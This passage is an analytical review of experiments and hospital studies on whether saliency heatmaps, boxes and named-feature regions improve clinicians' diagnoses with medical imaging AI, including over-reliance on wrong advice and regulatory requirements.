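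Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction and no explanation. That is true of the averages, but chance could easily account for the ranking. Even the difference between the best and worst outputs, 8.1 points, had an interval from −20.7 to +4.4 (p = 0.27), and the Grad-CAM average was closer than the text average to that of the answer alone. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups, so each combination of output and order had only about 19 people. The result does not support the idea that heatmaps help physicians, but it can't establish that they do harm.

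In their preprint, Xu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the cases the AI got wrong, which is that the physicians resisted bad advice by relying on their own expertise. Their evidence is that the physicians' accuracy barely changed in these cases with any of the outputs. Accuracy is poorly suited to testing this. Suppose a physician mistakes a Lyme disease rash for psoriasis, then changes her answer to atopic dermatitis because the AI wrongly suggests it. She has followed bad advice, but her accuracy is zero both times, so the analysis records no effect.

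Most of the physicians' unaided answers were wrong, so this could have happened often. If their unaided accuracy on the images the AI got wrong was also about 11.5%, it could have fallen by at most 11.5 points. The laypeople started near 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would test their resistance directly.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, to allow for its difficulty. They classified participants as "deferential" if they were right on some images where the AI was right, but on none where it was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than physicians (0.4 to 13.0).

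This label also doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two AI-error images wrong in 78% of cases, and so would usually meet that part of the definition. A layperson who ignored the AI and was right 69.7% of the time would get both wrong in only 9%. The label is therefore reasonably informative about laypeople but nearly useless for physicians on this task. This overlap also partly explains why participants labeled deferential had lower unaided accuracy, which both the preprint and Zewe present as a finding about who is most easily misled.

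Experience may still protect physicians. Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices treat it as part of the evidence. That is plausible and fits the reactions of junior and senior clinicians in Wysocki and colleagues' interviews. But the geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' trial were specialists, most with over a decade of experience, and their accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong. Unlike the physicians, they were choosing among six options in their own specialty and got enough cases right without the AI for wrong advice to lower their accuracy.

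### Confidence and order

An explanation could also be useful if it made clinicians' confidence better match their accuracy. The physicians' confidence rose significantly with Grad-CAM (by 2.8 points, 0.5 to 5.1) and with text (by 3.5 points, 1.2 to 5.8), but not with the answer alone or with similar images. Grad-CAM therefore raised confidence a little but improved accuracy no more than the answer alone did.

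Whether the rise in confidence was bad depends on which physicians became more confident. With text, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 for physicians without AI, so the more confident physicians were also more often right. When the AI was wrong, the outputs without text made confidence a poorer match for accuracy. The analysis pools Grad-CAM with the other outputs that had no text, so it doesn't isolate the heatmap's effect. For laypeople, Grad-CAM raised confidence by 0.8 points, less than the 1.9 points for the answer alone, and the difference was not significant.

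In its account, Columbia DBMI emphasises that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became noticeably more likely to defer to it. The preprint's evidence for this uses the same definition of deference. Among physicians, the deferential share rose most with text, by 19 points. Final accuracy hardly depended on the order, with a difference of 0.5 points for laypeople (−1.7 to 2.6) and −2.0 points for physicians (−9.1 to 5.0).

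It makes sense for an experiment to ask doctors for a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer, because this records what each doctor would have decided alone. Researchers can then count how many right diagnoses doctors changed to wrong ones after seeing the AI's output, and how many wrong ones they corrected. However, this procedure may not match how a hospital would use the software if the heatmap is already on the screen when the radiologist opens the image.

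The task was artificial in other ways too. The physicians did not have the patient's medical history, could not examine or question the patient, and knew they were being tested. Lyme disease is much easier to recognise if the patient mentions a tick bite. Such information might help physicians reject a wrong answer, with or without a heatmap.

### A positive result with dermatologists

Explanations have sometimes done better than the AI's answer alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) built a system that gives specific dermatological reasons for classifying a skin lesion as melanoma or an ordinary mole. Dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses with this system than with conventional AI, and they trusted it more. Xu and colleagues cite this study as agreeing with their own finding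 that accuracy did not differ significantly between forms of explanation.

A later study of the same approach did find a difference in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed lesions with the AI's predictions, both with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of melanomas and harmless moles they classified correctly) rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. The gain of 2.8 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.013), and the published effect size implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 5.0 points.

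This is the comparison needed to test usefulness, and it included more clinicians than most studies in the field. Each dermatologist took part in both phases, so differences in skill between people cannot explain the result. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, but it fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. A test that counts only the numbers of rises and falls would give a p-value of about 0.08, so the statistical significance depends partly on the gains being larger than the losses.

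If dermatologists always worked with the plain predictions before the explanations, some of the 2.8 points could come from practice or from getting used to the AI. If half the participants started with the explanations instead, practice would affect both conditions equally.

The explanations also included more than a heatmap. They gave reasons designed to resemble a dermatologist's, so a reader could check whether the lesion had the feature that the system named. A heatmap only marks a place on the mole, and the dermatologist has to guess what the AI found there. The improvement is therefore evidence for explanations in clinical terms. Another study arm, with the highlighted areas but no stated reasons, would be needed to test whether the areas contributed anything.

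In the breast cancer study by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, more detailed explanations did not reliably improve clinicians' diagnoses. Each level of explanation added detail to the previous one, so the study compares amounts of explanation more than it tests a heatmap.

The dermatologists' gain of 2.8 points is consistent with the other experiments. It lies inside the interval for Grad-CAM with laypeople (−3.0 to +4.4) and well inside the interval for the geneticists (−11.5 to +6.5). Among the neurosurgeons, the extra gain from SmoothGrad was 0.8 points. All of these results are consistent with a heatmap adding 1 or 2 points of accuracy, or none.

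## Regions, boxes and heatmaps when the AI is wrong

A heatmap that makes doctors more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether right or wrong, may do harm that doesn't show up in average accuracy. To measure that harm, researchers need enough wrong answers, so some write the AI's advice themselves.

### Boxes and example images

In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest X-rays with help from "ChestAId", which their instructions described as a deep learning tool that performed about as well as experts. The tool did not exist, and the researchers had prepared the advice so that it was right for six of each physician's X-rays and wrong for two. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of all participants were residents.

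For each case, physicians read a short clinical note, examined the X-ray and then opened the AI's advice, which they could accept, edit or reject. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led the AI to its diagnosis. The others saw a typical example of the diagnosis next to the patient's X-ray, with a statement that the AI had found the two similar.

| | Boxes | Example images |
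|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the AI's advice was right, physicians who saw boxes did clearly better than those who did not (adjusted p < 0.001). When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong in both groups, with no significant difference between them. If every reading is treated as independent, the rough 95% confidence interval for that difference is −10.7 to +5.7 percentage points, so the boxes could have done appreciable harm or some good.

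Two films account for much of the advantage of boxes over example images when the AI's advice was right. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, accuracy was 97% with boxes and 80% with example images. For a rib fracture, it was 64% and 46%. Without these two films, the advantage of boxes falls from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7. A rib fracture is easy to overlook, and a box shows the reader where to look for it, which an example image from another patient can't do.

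The films with wrong advice suggest, from very small numbers, that a box may make a non-existent finding more convincing but may also lead the reader to a real one that the AI has misnamed. When the advice was pneumonia but the chest was normal, 6 of 28 physicians with boxes gave the right answer, compared with 11 of 28 with example images. When the rib fracture was labelled a lung nodule, 6 of 27 with boxes were right, compared with 2 of 31 with example images.

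The experiment had no arm in which physicians saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so the 7.5 points measure only how much better boxes were than example images. The boxes may have helped, the example images may have confused the physicians, or both. The physicians also didn't record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so wrong advice may not have caused all the errors that followed it.

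Three radiologists prepared the boxes, so the boxes were plausible by construction, and there was no model for them to be faithful to. The experiment therefore tests the value of pointing to a place an expert chose, and provides little evidence about the value of explaining a classifier. The radiologists drew tighter boxes when the AI's stated confidence was high. Because the researchers had picked that confidence at random, between 65% and 94%, a tighter box was no more likely to accompany right advice than wrong advice.

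Physicians who saw boxes spent about four seconds less on the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers combined speed and agreement in a score they call simple trust, which is highest when people quickly adopt the AI's answer. Boxes raised this score significantly in both cases, and the researchers warn that this could increase over-reliance. For wrong advice, most of the difference probably comes from speed, because final accuracy was nearly the same in both groups. A box also takes less time to look at than a second X-ray, so physicians who saw boxes may have decided faster without being less careful.

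When the AI's advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with example images only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence sway non-radiologists, while radiologists are sceptical of example images shown with low confidence. These results come from follow-up comparisons within subgroups and need repeating before anyone designs a product around them. The physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness and their confidence in their diagnoses did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so their opinions would not have revealed any of these differences.

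### The same advice with and without a mark

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared written advice with and without an annotation on the film showing where the condition was, a comparison the ChestAId experiment lacked. Physicians used the advice to diagnose chest X-rays. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the advice to an AI or to an experienced radiologist. The analysis covers 222 physicians and six films. It leaves out a normal film, which had nothing to annotate, and one that lost its annotation through a technical fault.

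Annotations improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66% (p = 0.042). Radiologists' accuracy improved by 3.41%, which was not significant (p = 0.120). These are the paper's results for annotations, but Morton, in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, presents them as the effect of attributing the advice to an AI.

The main statistical estimate is that an annotation multiplies the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.85), but this applies only to advice labelled as human. The model allows a different effect for advice labelled as coming from an AI, where the 2.30 is multiplied by 0.57 to give about 1.3. That adjustment is uncertain (0.27 to 1.20), so annotations may work equally well under both labels, but the evidence of a benefit is considerably weaker for the AI label.

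Annotations seemed to help even radiologists a good deal on the film that participants found hardest. This fits the large gains for the rib fracture and the hernia in the ChestAId experiment. However, the two experiments appear to have used cases from the same earlier study, so they confirm each other less strongly than experiments on separate sets of films would.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so accepting it more often could only raise a physician's score, and an annotation that made every physician accept all of it would have scored best. The results show that annotations can reduce under-reliance, but the experiment could not detect over-reliance.

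Another group of researchers did test wrong advice with and without boxes. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results from a sham AI that called four cancers normal and eight healthy chests abnormal. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal. Six radiologists took part, but the analysis leaves out one who didn't fully believe the cover story.

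| Errors on the films the AI got wrong | No AI | AI's answer only | AI's answer with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (AI said "normal") | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| False alarms (AI said "abnormal") | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The AI's wrong answers caused much more harm than the boxes offset. Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, which was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the fall in false alarms was not (p = 0.19).

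Boxes appeared only where the AI reported an abnormality, so the four cancers it missed had no box in any session, and the significant result can't be due to marks on those films. The researchers suggest that boxes on other films saved the radiologists effort and left them more attention for films without one. A simpler explanation is practice, since the session with boxes always came last. Also, only five radiologists read the four films, so a difference of 12 percentage points amounts to two or three readings.

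Telling the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved in the patient's file reduced false alarms about as much as the boxes did. In the session where they were told this, which had no boxes, the false alarm rate was again 80.5%, compared with 86.0% when they believed the results would be saved (p = 0.03). Some over-reliance may therefore come from reluctance to contradict a result on record, which no explanation of the image would remove.

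### Heatmaps from real networks

Experts or experimenters can put a box anywhere, but a heatmap depends on what a network computes. The heatmap may highlight the wrong place, which an alert doctor could treat as a warning.

The most favourable result on wrong advice comes from mammography. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images.

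| Altered recommendations that the radiologists followed | AI's answer only | With Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown before the radiologist decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Recommendation shown after a first decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Halving over-reliance would be a major benefit, but the heatmaps may not have caused it. The radiologists saw them in the last session, after they had already read every mammogram twice.

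The way the researchers created the errors may also have made them easier to spot. They altered the recommendations, but a network had computed the heatmaps. If a heatmap still reflected the network's original output, it could have contradicted the altered recommendation and exposed the error. AuntMinnieEurope's article does not say whether the heatmaps matched the altered recommendations. When a network makes an error of its own, the answer and the heatmap come from the same calculation, so the heatmap is less likely to reveal the error.

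The published statistics also need checking. The counts for recommendations shown first give an odds ratio of 0.38, but the adjusted odds ratio is 0.56, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.71, which excludes 0.38. Adjusting for differences between readers and cases can change an odds ratio, but this change is large and the article doesn't explain it.

Without heatmaps, the least experienced radiologists followed the altered advice most often (41.7% when the advice came first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced). They also improved most with heatmaps. Each experience level had only two radiologists, so these differences may reflect the individuals more than their experience.

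Kayser and colleagues avoided the two main weaknesses of the mammography experiment by randomising the order of the conditions for each participant and using explanations from the same network that had made the errors. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2% lower with a written explanation than with a saliency map, and 7.3% lower than with both together. They do not highlight a similar difference between the saliency map and the AI's answer alone. The saliency map therefore looks less risky than a written explanation, but there is little sign that it protected doctors from the AI's errors in general.

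Text explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree with the AI. Participants agreed with it 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When a wrong suggestion came with a text explanation that expert radiologists had rated highly, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree than when there was no explanation. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern among laypeople judging moles.

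The participants may have resisted the heatmaps' influence partly because they disliked them. They believed that each of the four conditions used a different AI and judged the one with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all four were equally accurate. About 41% ranked the heatmap version last. If scepticism kept them from following wrong advice, a more attractive map, with clean regions instead of blobs, could make them more likely to follow it even if the map contained the same information.

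Readings also took longer with a heatmap (39.6 seconds on average) than with the AI's answer alone (36.0 seconds), though not as long as with text (42.8 seconds). In the ChestAId experiment, physicians were faster with boxes than with example images, but this doesn't show that boxes are faster than no explanation.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* is a small breast imaging study in which four radiologists used an AI's prediction, its certainty and a heatmap. The heatmap alone did not significantly increase their accuracy, though three of the four valued it as a check on the algorithm. They reported that a certainty of 70% to 80%, together with a plausible heatmap, led them to revise their initial decision.

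This rule works only if wrong predictions tend to come with implausible heatmaps. In Jin and colleagues' tests on brain and knee scans, most saliency methods did not reliably show this difference. A heatmap can also look plausible when the classifier used the right area but gave the wrong diagnosis, such as labelling a partly collapsed lung as pneumonia.

### A heatmap before the answer

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the heatmap from the AI's answer by showing the heatmap first to 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant received three random examinations from a set of 21 arm and hand X-ray examinations and decided whether there was a pathology such as a fracture. They decided again after seeing the heatmap, then again after seeing the AI's answer and its confidence. The AI was right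 on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

| Accuracy | Before any AI output | After the heatmap | After the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Pathology present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No pathology | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

The heatmap made almost no difference overall, and nearly all of the improvement came with the answer. When a pathology was present, accuracy fell significantly after the heatmap (p = 0.015) and then recovered. The fall was larger for students (from 63.3% to 50.7%) than for qualified radiographers (from 68.4% to 64.5%). The paper's text gives the fall as 8.2 percentage points, which is the average for the two groups, while the pooled figures in the table give 4.2.

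One reason may be that a heatmap is ambiguous without the AI's answer. The software produced a map for every image, including those the AI classified as normal, so a participant who saw a red patch on a wrist couldn't tell whether the AI had found a fracture there or had checked that area and found none.

The design also made the task hard for participants. Their accuracy before any AI output was close to the 50% that guessing would give on a yes-or-no question, and 43% of them took part on a mobile phone, where a fine fracture line would be difficult to see. They judged single images before and after the heatmap but whole examinations after the AI's answer, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others. Everyone saw the heatmap before the answer, so the study can't show what a heatmap adds to an answer.

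The AI's poor performance may also have changed how people responded to it. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell during the study from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Other experiments have had high error rates too. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), which compared saliency maps with similar images for chest X-rays, deliberately limited the AI's accuracy to 66.67%. A radiologist whose software is wrong once in 50 films has less reason to become suspicious, so over-reliance on a given wrong answer could be greater in a hospital than in these experiments.

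### Regions with named features

The strongest evidence for region-based explanations comes from Chanda and colleagues' system for diagnosing melanoma, which marks regions of a mole and names the features that support the diagnosis.

Both experiments with this system compared it with conventional AI that gave no explanation. The gains in confidence and trust come from the first, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Its abstract does not report a gain in accuracy, so clinicians may have become more confident in some wrong diagnoses.

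The evidence on accuracy comes from the second experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, which found a gain of 2.8 percentage points in balanced accuracy. Each of the 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, so the gain is about half an image per dermatologist. It is an average over all the AI's predictions, so accuracy could have fallen when the AI was wrong.

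The first experiment also found that the system's explanations agreed closely with those of dermatologists. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to how the network reached its answer. If the network didn't use the features it named, the explanation could make a wrong answer look well supported. A dermatologist might catch this if the named feature is plainly absent from the marked region, which is an advantage over an unlabelled heatmap. But if the presence of the feature is a matter of judgement, the explanation may persuade her that it is there.

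In the second experiment, the researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, as a sign of mental effort. Dermatologists made more fixations on complex lesions and when they disagreed with the AI. This is mildly reassuring, because people who accepted advice without thought would have little reason to look harder when they disagreed with it.

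Difficult lesions could also explain the link between disagreement and effort by causing both. The dermatologists' extra fixations could have come from checking the marked region against the named feature, or from ignoring the explanation and examining the rest of the mole. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers would need to compare how long people look at the marked region when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

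### Regions and pixels for the same model

There is no good evidence on whether regions help clinicians more or less than pixel-level maps when the model and cases are the same. None of these experiments compared readers shown a pixel-level map with readers shown regions built from the same scores.

Comparing results between experiments can't fill this gap, because the form of the mark varied with its source. Radiologists prepared the boxes in the ChestAId experiment, while networks computed the heatmaps for the mammograms and for Kayser and colleagues' chest X-rays. Grad-CAM's hottest point often missed the lung lesions on the CheXlocalize films, but a radiologist who knows the diagnosis will rarely misplace a box that badly. If boxes seem to help more than heatmaps, the reason could be their more accurate placement, and their clean edges may contribute nothing. XRAI regions, or boxes that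 software draws around the hot part of a heatmap, would still depend on where the network's scores are high.

There is even less evidence on pixel-level maps, because many of the experiments used Grad-CAM, which has a coarse grid. The neurosurgeons who used SmoothGrad and the geneticists who used DeepLIFT saw pixel-level maps, but neither experiment tested showing the same scores as regions instead of a pixel-level map.

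Boxes and heatmaps also differ when the AI finds no abnormality. Detection software normally leaves the film unmarked, which a radiologist may take as reassurance. A saliency method can produce a heatmap for any prediction, including "normal". If the AI missed a tumour, the heatmap might still highlight it, but the radiologist would have to realise that a highlighted area can contain something the AI had classified as harmless. Rainey and colleagues saw accuracy drop after they showed heatmaps without an answer, which suggests that people find such maps hard to interpret.

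The closest evidence on whether the form of the map matters comes from a study cited by Ud Din and colleagues, in which the effect of class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM) on clinicians' trust depended on how fine-grained the maps were. But this finding concerns trust rather than diagnoses, and because class activation maps are heatmaps at any level of detail, it doesn't show how heatmaps compare with regions.

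## Heatmaps in hospital use

In the experiments described so far, clinicians worked through sets of images that researchers chose. In a hospital, the doctor reading the pneumonia film has other patients waiting and other evidence to consider, and can ignore the heatmap.

Ud Din and colleagues class four of the 51 studies they reviewed as prospective clinical deployments, in which clinicians used explanations with real or nearly real patients. Elsewhere, they call one of the four, a study in two emergency departments, the only real-world deployment. The lower count seems more accurate, because in at least one of the other three, nobody used the AI while examining a patient.

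### Chest X-rays in two emergency departments

UC San Diego Health introduced an AI tool for chest X-rays in March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes how physicians responded. The tool coloured each pixel by the probability that it showed consolidation, and physicians could view this heatmap alongside the original X-ray on any workstation in the department. Over one month, researchers questioned 45 emergency physicians at work about 202 X-rays.

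The heatmap these physicians saw was the network's own output, a probability for every pixel, and did not come from Grad-CAM. The survey had three questions: whether the map was easy to use, whether it contributed to the physician's decisions, and if so, how. The study didn't compare diagnoses before and after physicians saw the map. The original paper therefore doesn't support Ud Din and colleagues' claims that the physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

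Physicians said that the map had contributed to their decisions for 41 of the 202 X-rays (20%). They could name more than one kind of decision:

| Decision | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Further tests | 11 |
| Length of stay in the emergency department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
| Admission or discharge | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

The physicians reported that the map contributed to the final diagnosis in six cases (3%), which contradicts the review's statement that nothing changed. Their answers don't show whether the map improved those diagnoses.

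Some physicians told the researchers that the map had revealed faint consolidation they had missed. Others had ordered COVID-19 tests because of it, and some of these tests came back positive. These cases suggest a benefit, but the paper doesn't report how many tests came back negative or how often the map misled someone. In earlier testing, the network's specificity was 72.6%, which means about 27 false alarms for every 100 films without the finding.

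The sample may also be unrepresentative. The 202 X-rays were about 11% of those the network analysed, and physicians were free to decline the survey. Each physician answered for 4.5 X-rays on average, so a few enthusiasts or sceptics could have shifted the result considerably. ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department* quotes Hsiao, one of the tool's developers, as saying emergency doctors found the tool useful in a quarter of their patients. If he was referring to this survey, his figure is close to the residents' 26% but well above the attending physicians' 17%.

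The study by Carlile and colleagues could not separate the heatmap's effect from the AI's, because the AI gave its answer as a heatmap. They could have displayed a single probability instead, but chose a heatmap so that physicians would weigh it against the rest of the clinical picture. A comparison with physicians who saw only the probability would have shown whether that choice mattered.

### The other three prospective studies

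The most favourable result comes from a 2025 study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues of carotid stenosis, a narrowing of the arteries in the neck that supply the brain. Its title describes real-time explainable AI that grades the narrowing from ultrasound videos. Ud Din and colleagues list Grad-CAM as the method in their review and report that diagnosis improved significantly across three centres. They don't give the size of the improvement in their main text, or say whether clinicians also graded scans with the AI's grade but no heatmap. The grade may therefore account for all of the improvement, as the AI's answer did for most of the neurosurgeons' gain with SmoothGrad.

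A map could plausibly help with this task, though. *Inflated 3D Convolution-Transformer for Weakly-supervised Carotid Stenosis Grading with Ultrasound Videos* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2023), apparently an earlier paper from the same group, mentions the need to locate the narrowest part of the artery and outline the vessel there. Unlike a grade alone, a map that directed the clinician to the right place in a long video could save time.

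Video also makes the map harder to trust. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* warns that a heatmap may look anatomically plausible on one stored frame and change on the next. If the highlighted area jumps while the probe is almost still, the clinician has to decide which frame's heatmap to trust. Experiments with single images can't show how well people make that decision.

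For their obstetric study, *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded scans at two hospitals and later ran their model on 100 of the videos, so the model was not in live use. Rather than producing heatmaps, it outlines anatomical structures and scores features such as symmetry and magnification to help the person scanning take a better picture. Forty-six clinicians from six hospitals each looked at 12 example images and said whether the outlines and scores were useful. The six hospitals were where these clinicians worked, and had not necessarily adopted the AI.

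The clinicians found the scores useful in 75.0% of cases. Trainees found them useful least often (66.7%), though they presumably have the most to learn from feedback. Clinicians also tended to find the feedback less useful when the image was poor, which is when the person scanning most needs advice. Bashir and colleagues did not test whether the feedback improved anyone's scans. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a smaller reader study of fetal ultrasound, tested the AI's prediction with and without an explanation. Ten clinicians estimated the age of the fetus with an average error of 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the prediction, and 14.3 days with both the prediction and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant (p = 0.6).

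The fourth study, *ItpCtrl-AI* by Pham, Brecheisen and colleagues, describes a system that reads chest X-rays. The researchers recorded radiologists' eye movements, turned them into heatmaps, and used these to teach the AI where to look for abnormalities. The review counts this as a deployment, but *AI tool trained on radiologist eye movement*, published in Becker's Hospital Review in February 2025, reported that the researchers were still working with a cancer centre to train the system. It was therefore probably not in routine use at the time of the study.

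Heatmaps learned from radiologists' gaze should look plausible to other radiologists, but whether they show what the AI relied on would have to be tested separately. In the University of Arkansas article *New AI Tool Mimics Radiologist Gaze to Read Chest X-Rays*, Le, one of the developers, says that people are more likely to trust an AI if they understand its reasoning and limitations. More trust would be an improvement only where the AI is reliable.

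### Why hospital use may differ from experiments

Unlike the participants in many experiments, a hospital doctor usually knows the patient's history and can often order another test. The effect of this extra information can be estimated with Bayes' rule. In its earlier testing, the San Diego network had a sensitivity of 82.8% and a specificity of 72.6%. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 0.828/0.274, or about 3.0, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.172/0.726, or about 0.24. These are the results for three invented patients:

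| Chance of pneumonia before the AI's output | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 3% |
| 50% | 75% | 19% |
| 80% | 92% | 49% |

Suppose the doctor orders a COVID-19 test whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 20%. For the first two patients, her decision depends on the AI's result. She will test the third patient whatever the AI finds, so no heatmap can affect that decision. In the spring of 2020, emergency physicians probably saw many patients like the third, which may be one reason most of them reported no influence.

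The calculation assumes that the network's errors are unrelated to the patient's history and to the doctor's own reading of the film. If the doctor has already seen the opacity, a heatmap that highlights it gives her less information than the table suggests. Experiments that withhold the history may therefore exaggerate both the benefit and the harm of heatmaps.

A hurried physician might skip the heatmap or accept it without checking. Carlile and colleagues note that emergency physicians read films quickly and are prone to errors from fatigue, stress and switching between tasks. The San Diego heatmaps took an average of four minutes to generate, by which time some physicians may have made up their minds. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, a heatmap added 3.6 seconds to each reading. Over 100 films, that would add up to six minutes, which a busy radiologist might not think worthwhile.

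Physicians may never open some of the maps. In the San Diego survey, they reported whether the map had contributed to a decision, but not whether they had looked at it. If they had opened it for only half of the 202 X-rays, it would have contributed in about 41% of the cases where they saw it, compared with 20% of all cases. A hospital study that finds no effect needs a record of which maps people opened, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the maps were unhelpful or people didn't look at them.

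Even with such a record, comparing cases in which doctors opened the map with cases in which they didn't would be misleading. Doctors might open it mainly for the hardest films, when they are unsure. Their accuracy would then be lower with the map than without it, even if the map helped.

A doctor who opens a heatmap may still not examine it when it matters most. Ud Din and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

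### Products on the market and long-term effects

The prospective studies provide little evidence about products that hospitals can buy. The San Diego tool carried the label "for investigational use only", and Bashir and colleagues' model and ItpCtrl-AI were research systems. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a cleared product in routine hospital care by showing the same answers with and without its region marks.

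Ordinary hospital records can't easily replace such a study. When a hospital buys software that draws boxes around suspected nodules, it introduces the boxes and the AI's findings on the same day. If radiologists then detect more cancers, the records won't show how much the boxes contributed. The hospital may also have changed its scanners, its staff or the order in which radiologists read the films.

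Studies of AI in routine use can be large and long. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* describes an evaluation by Zhao and colleagues of AI quality control in 61,959 examinations over 36 months at 34 hospitals in Guizhou, China. The system checked image quality and did not explain diagnoses. The share of first-trimester scans that met the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%, but the published summary doesn't separate the AI's effect from that of other changes over the three years. Zhao and colleagues also caution that they have not established a direct link to the health of mothers or babies.

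None of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review measured patient outcomes or followed clinicians over time. The review's search ended in November 2025, so later work may have begun to address these gaps. The Guizhou evaluation provides long-term evidence on AI, but not on heatmaps or patient outcomes.

The long-term effects of heatmaps could be quite different from those in a single session. A radiologist who used the pneumonia classifier for a year might notice that its heatmap often highlights the hospital marker, and learn to discount the classifier's answer when it does. Or she might stop looking at the heatmap after a month, or come to depend on it and search the rest of the film less carefully.

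### What regulators require

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* interprets the European Union's AI Act as requiring any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users, but the Act's wording is less specific. For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A heatmap might help a developer meet the transparency requirement, but neither article requires evidence that the heatmap improves decisions.

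The two aims can also conflict, because a persuasive heatmap may increase the over-reliance that Article 14 is meant to guard against. Ud Din and colleagues object that regulators increasingly treat explanations as a safety measure, although nobody has shown that just any explanation makes AI safer. They cite an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions, either alone or with numerical information. The researchers designed the heatmaps by hand, so the result, like the one for the ChestAId boxes, doesn't test any saliency method.

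The four-criteria framework by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration includes usefulness to clinicians. But it is a research proposal, so it doesn't require developers to run a study with doctors before selling software that displays a heatmap.

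## The study that would settle the question

To find out whether pixel-level or region-based maps help clinicians, researchers would have to keep the classifier, the X-rays and the pixel scores the same and change only what readers see on the screen. For the pneumonia classifier, this takes six arms:

1. Unaided: the reader sees the film and a short clinical history.
2. AI only: the reader also sees the classifier's answer and its score, such as "pneumonia, 0.82".
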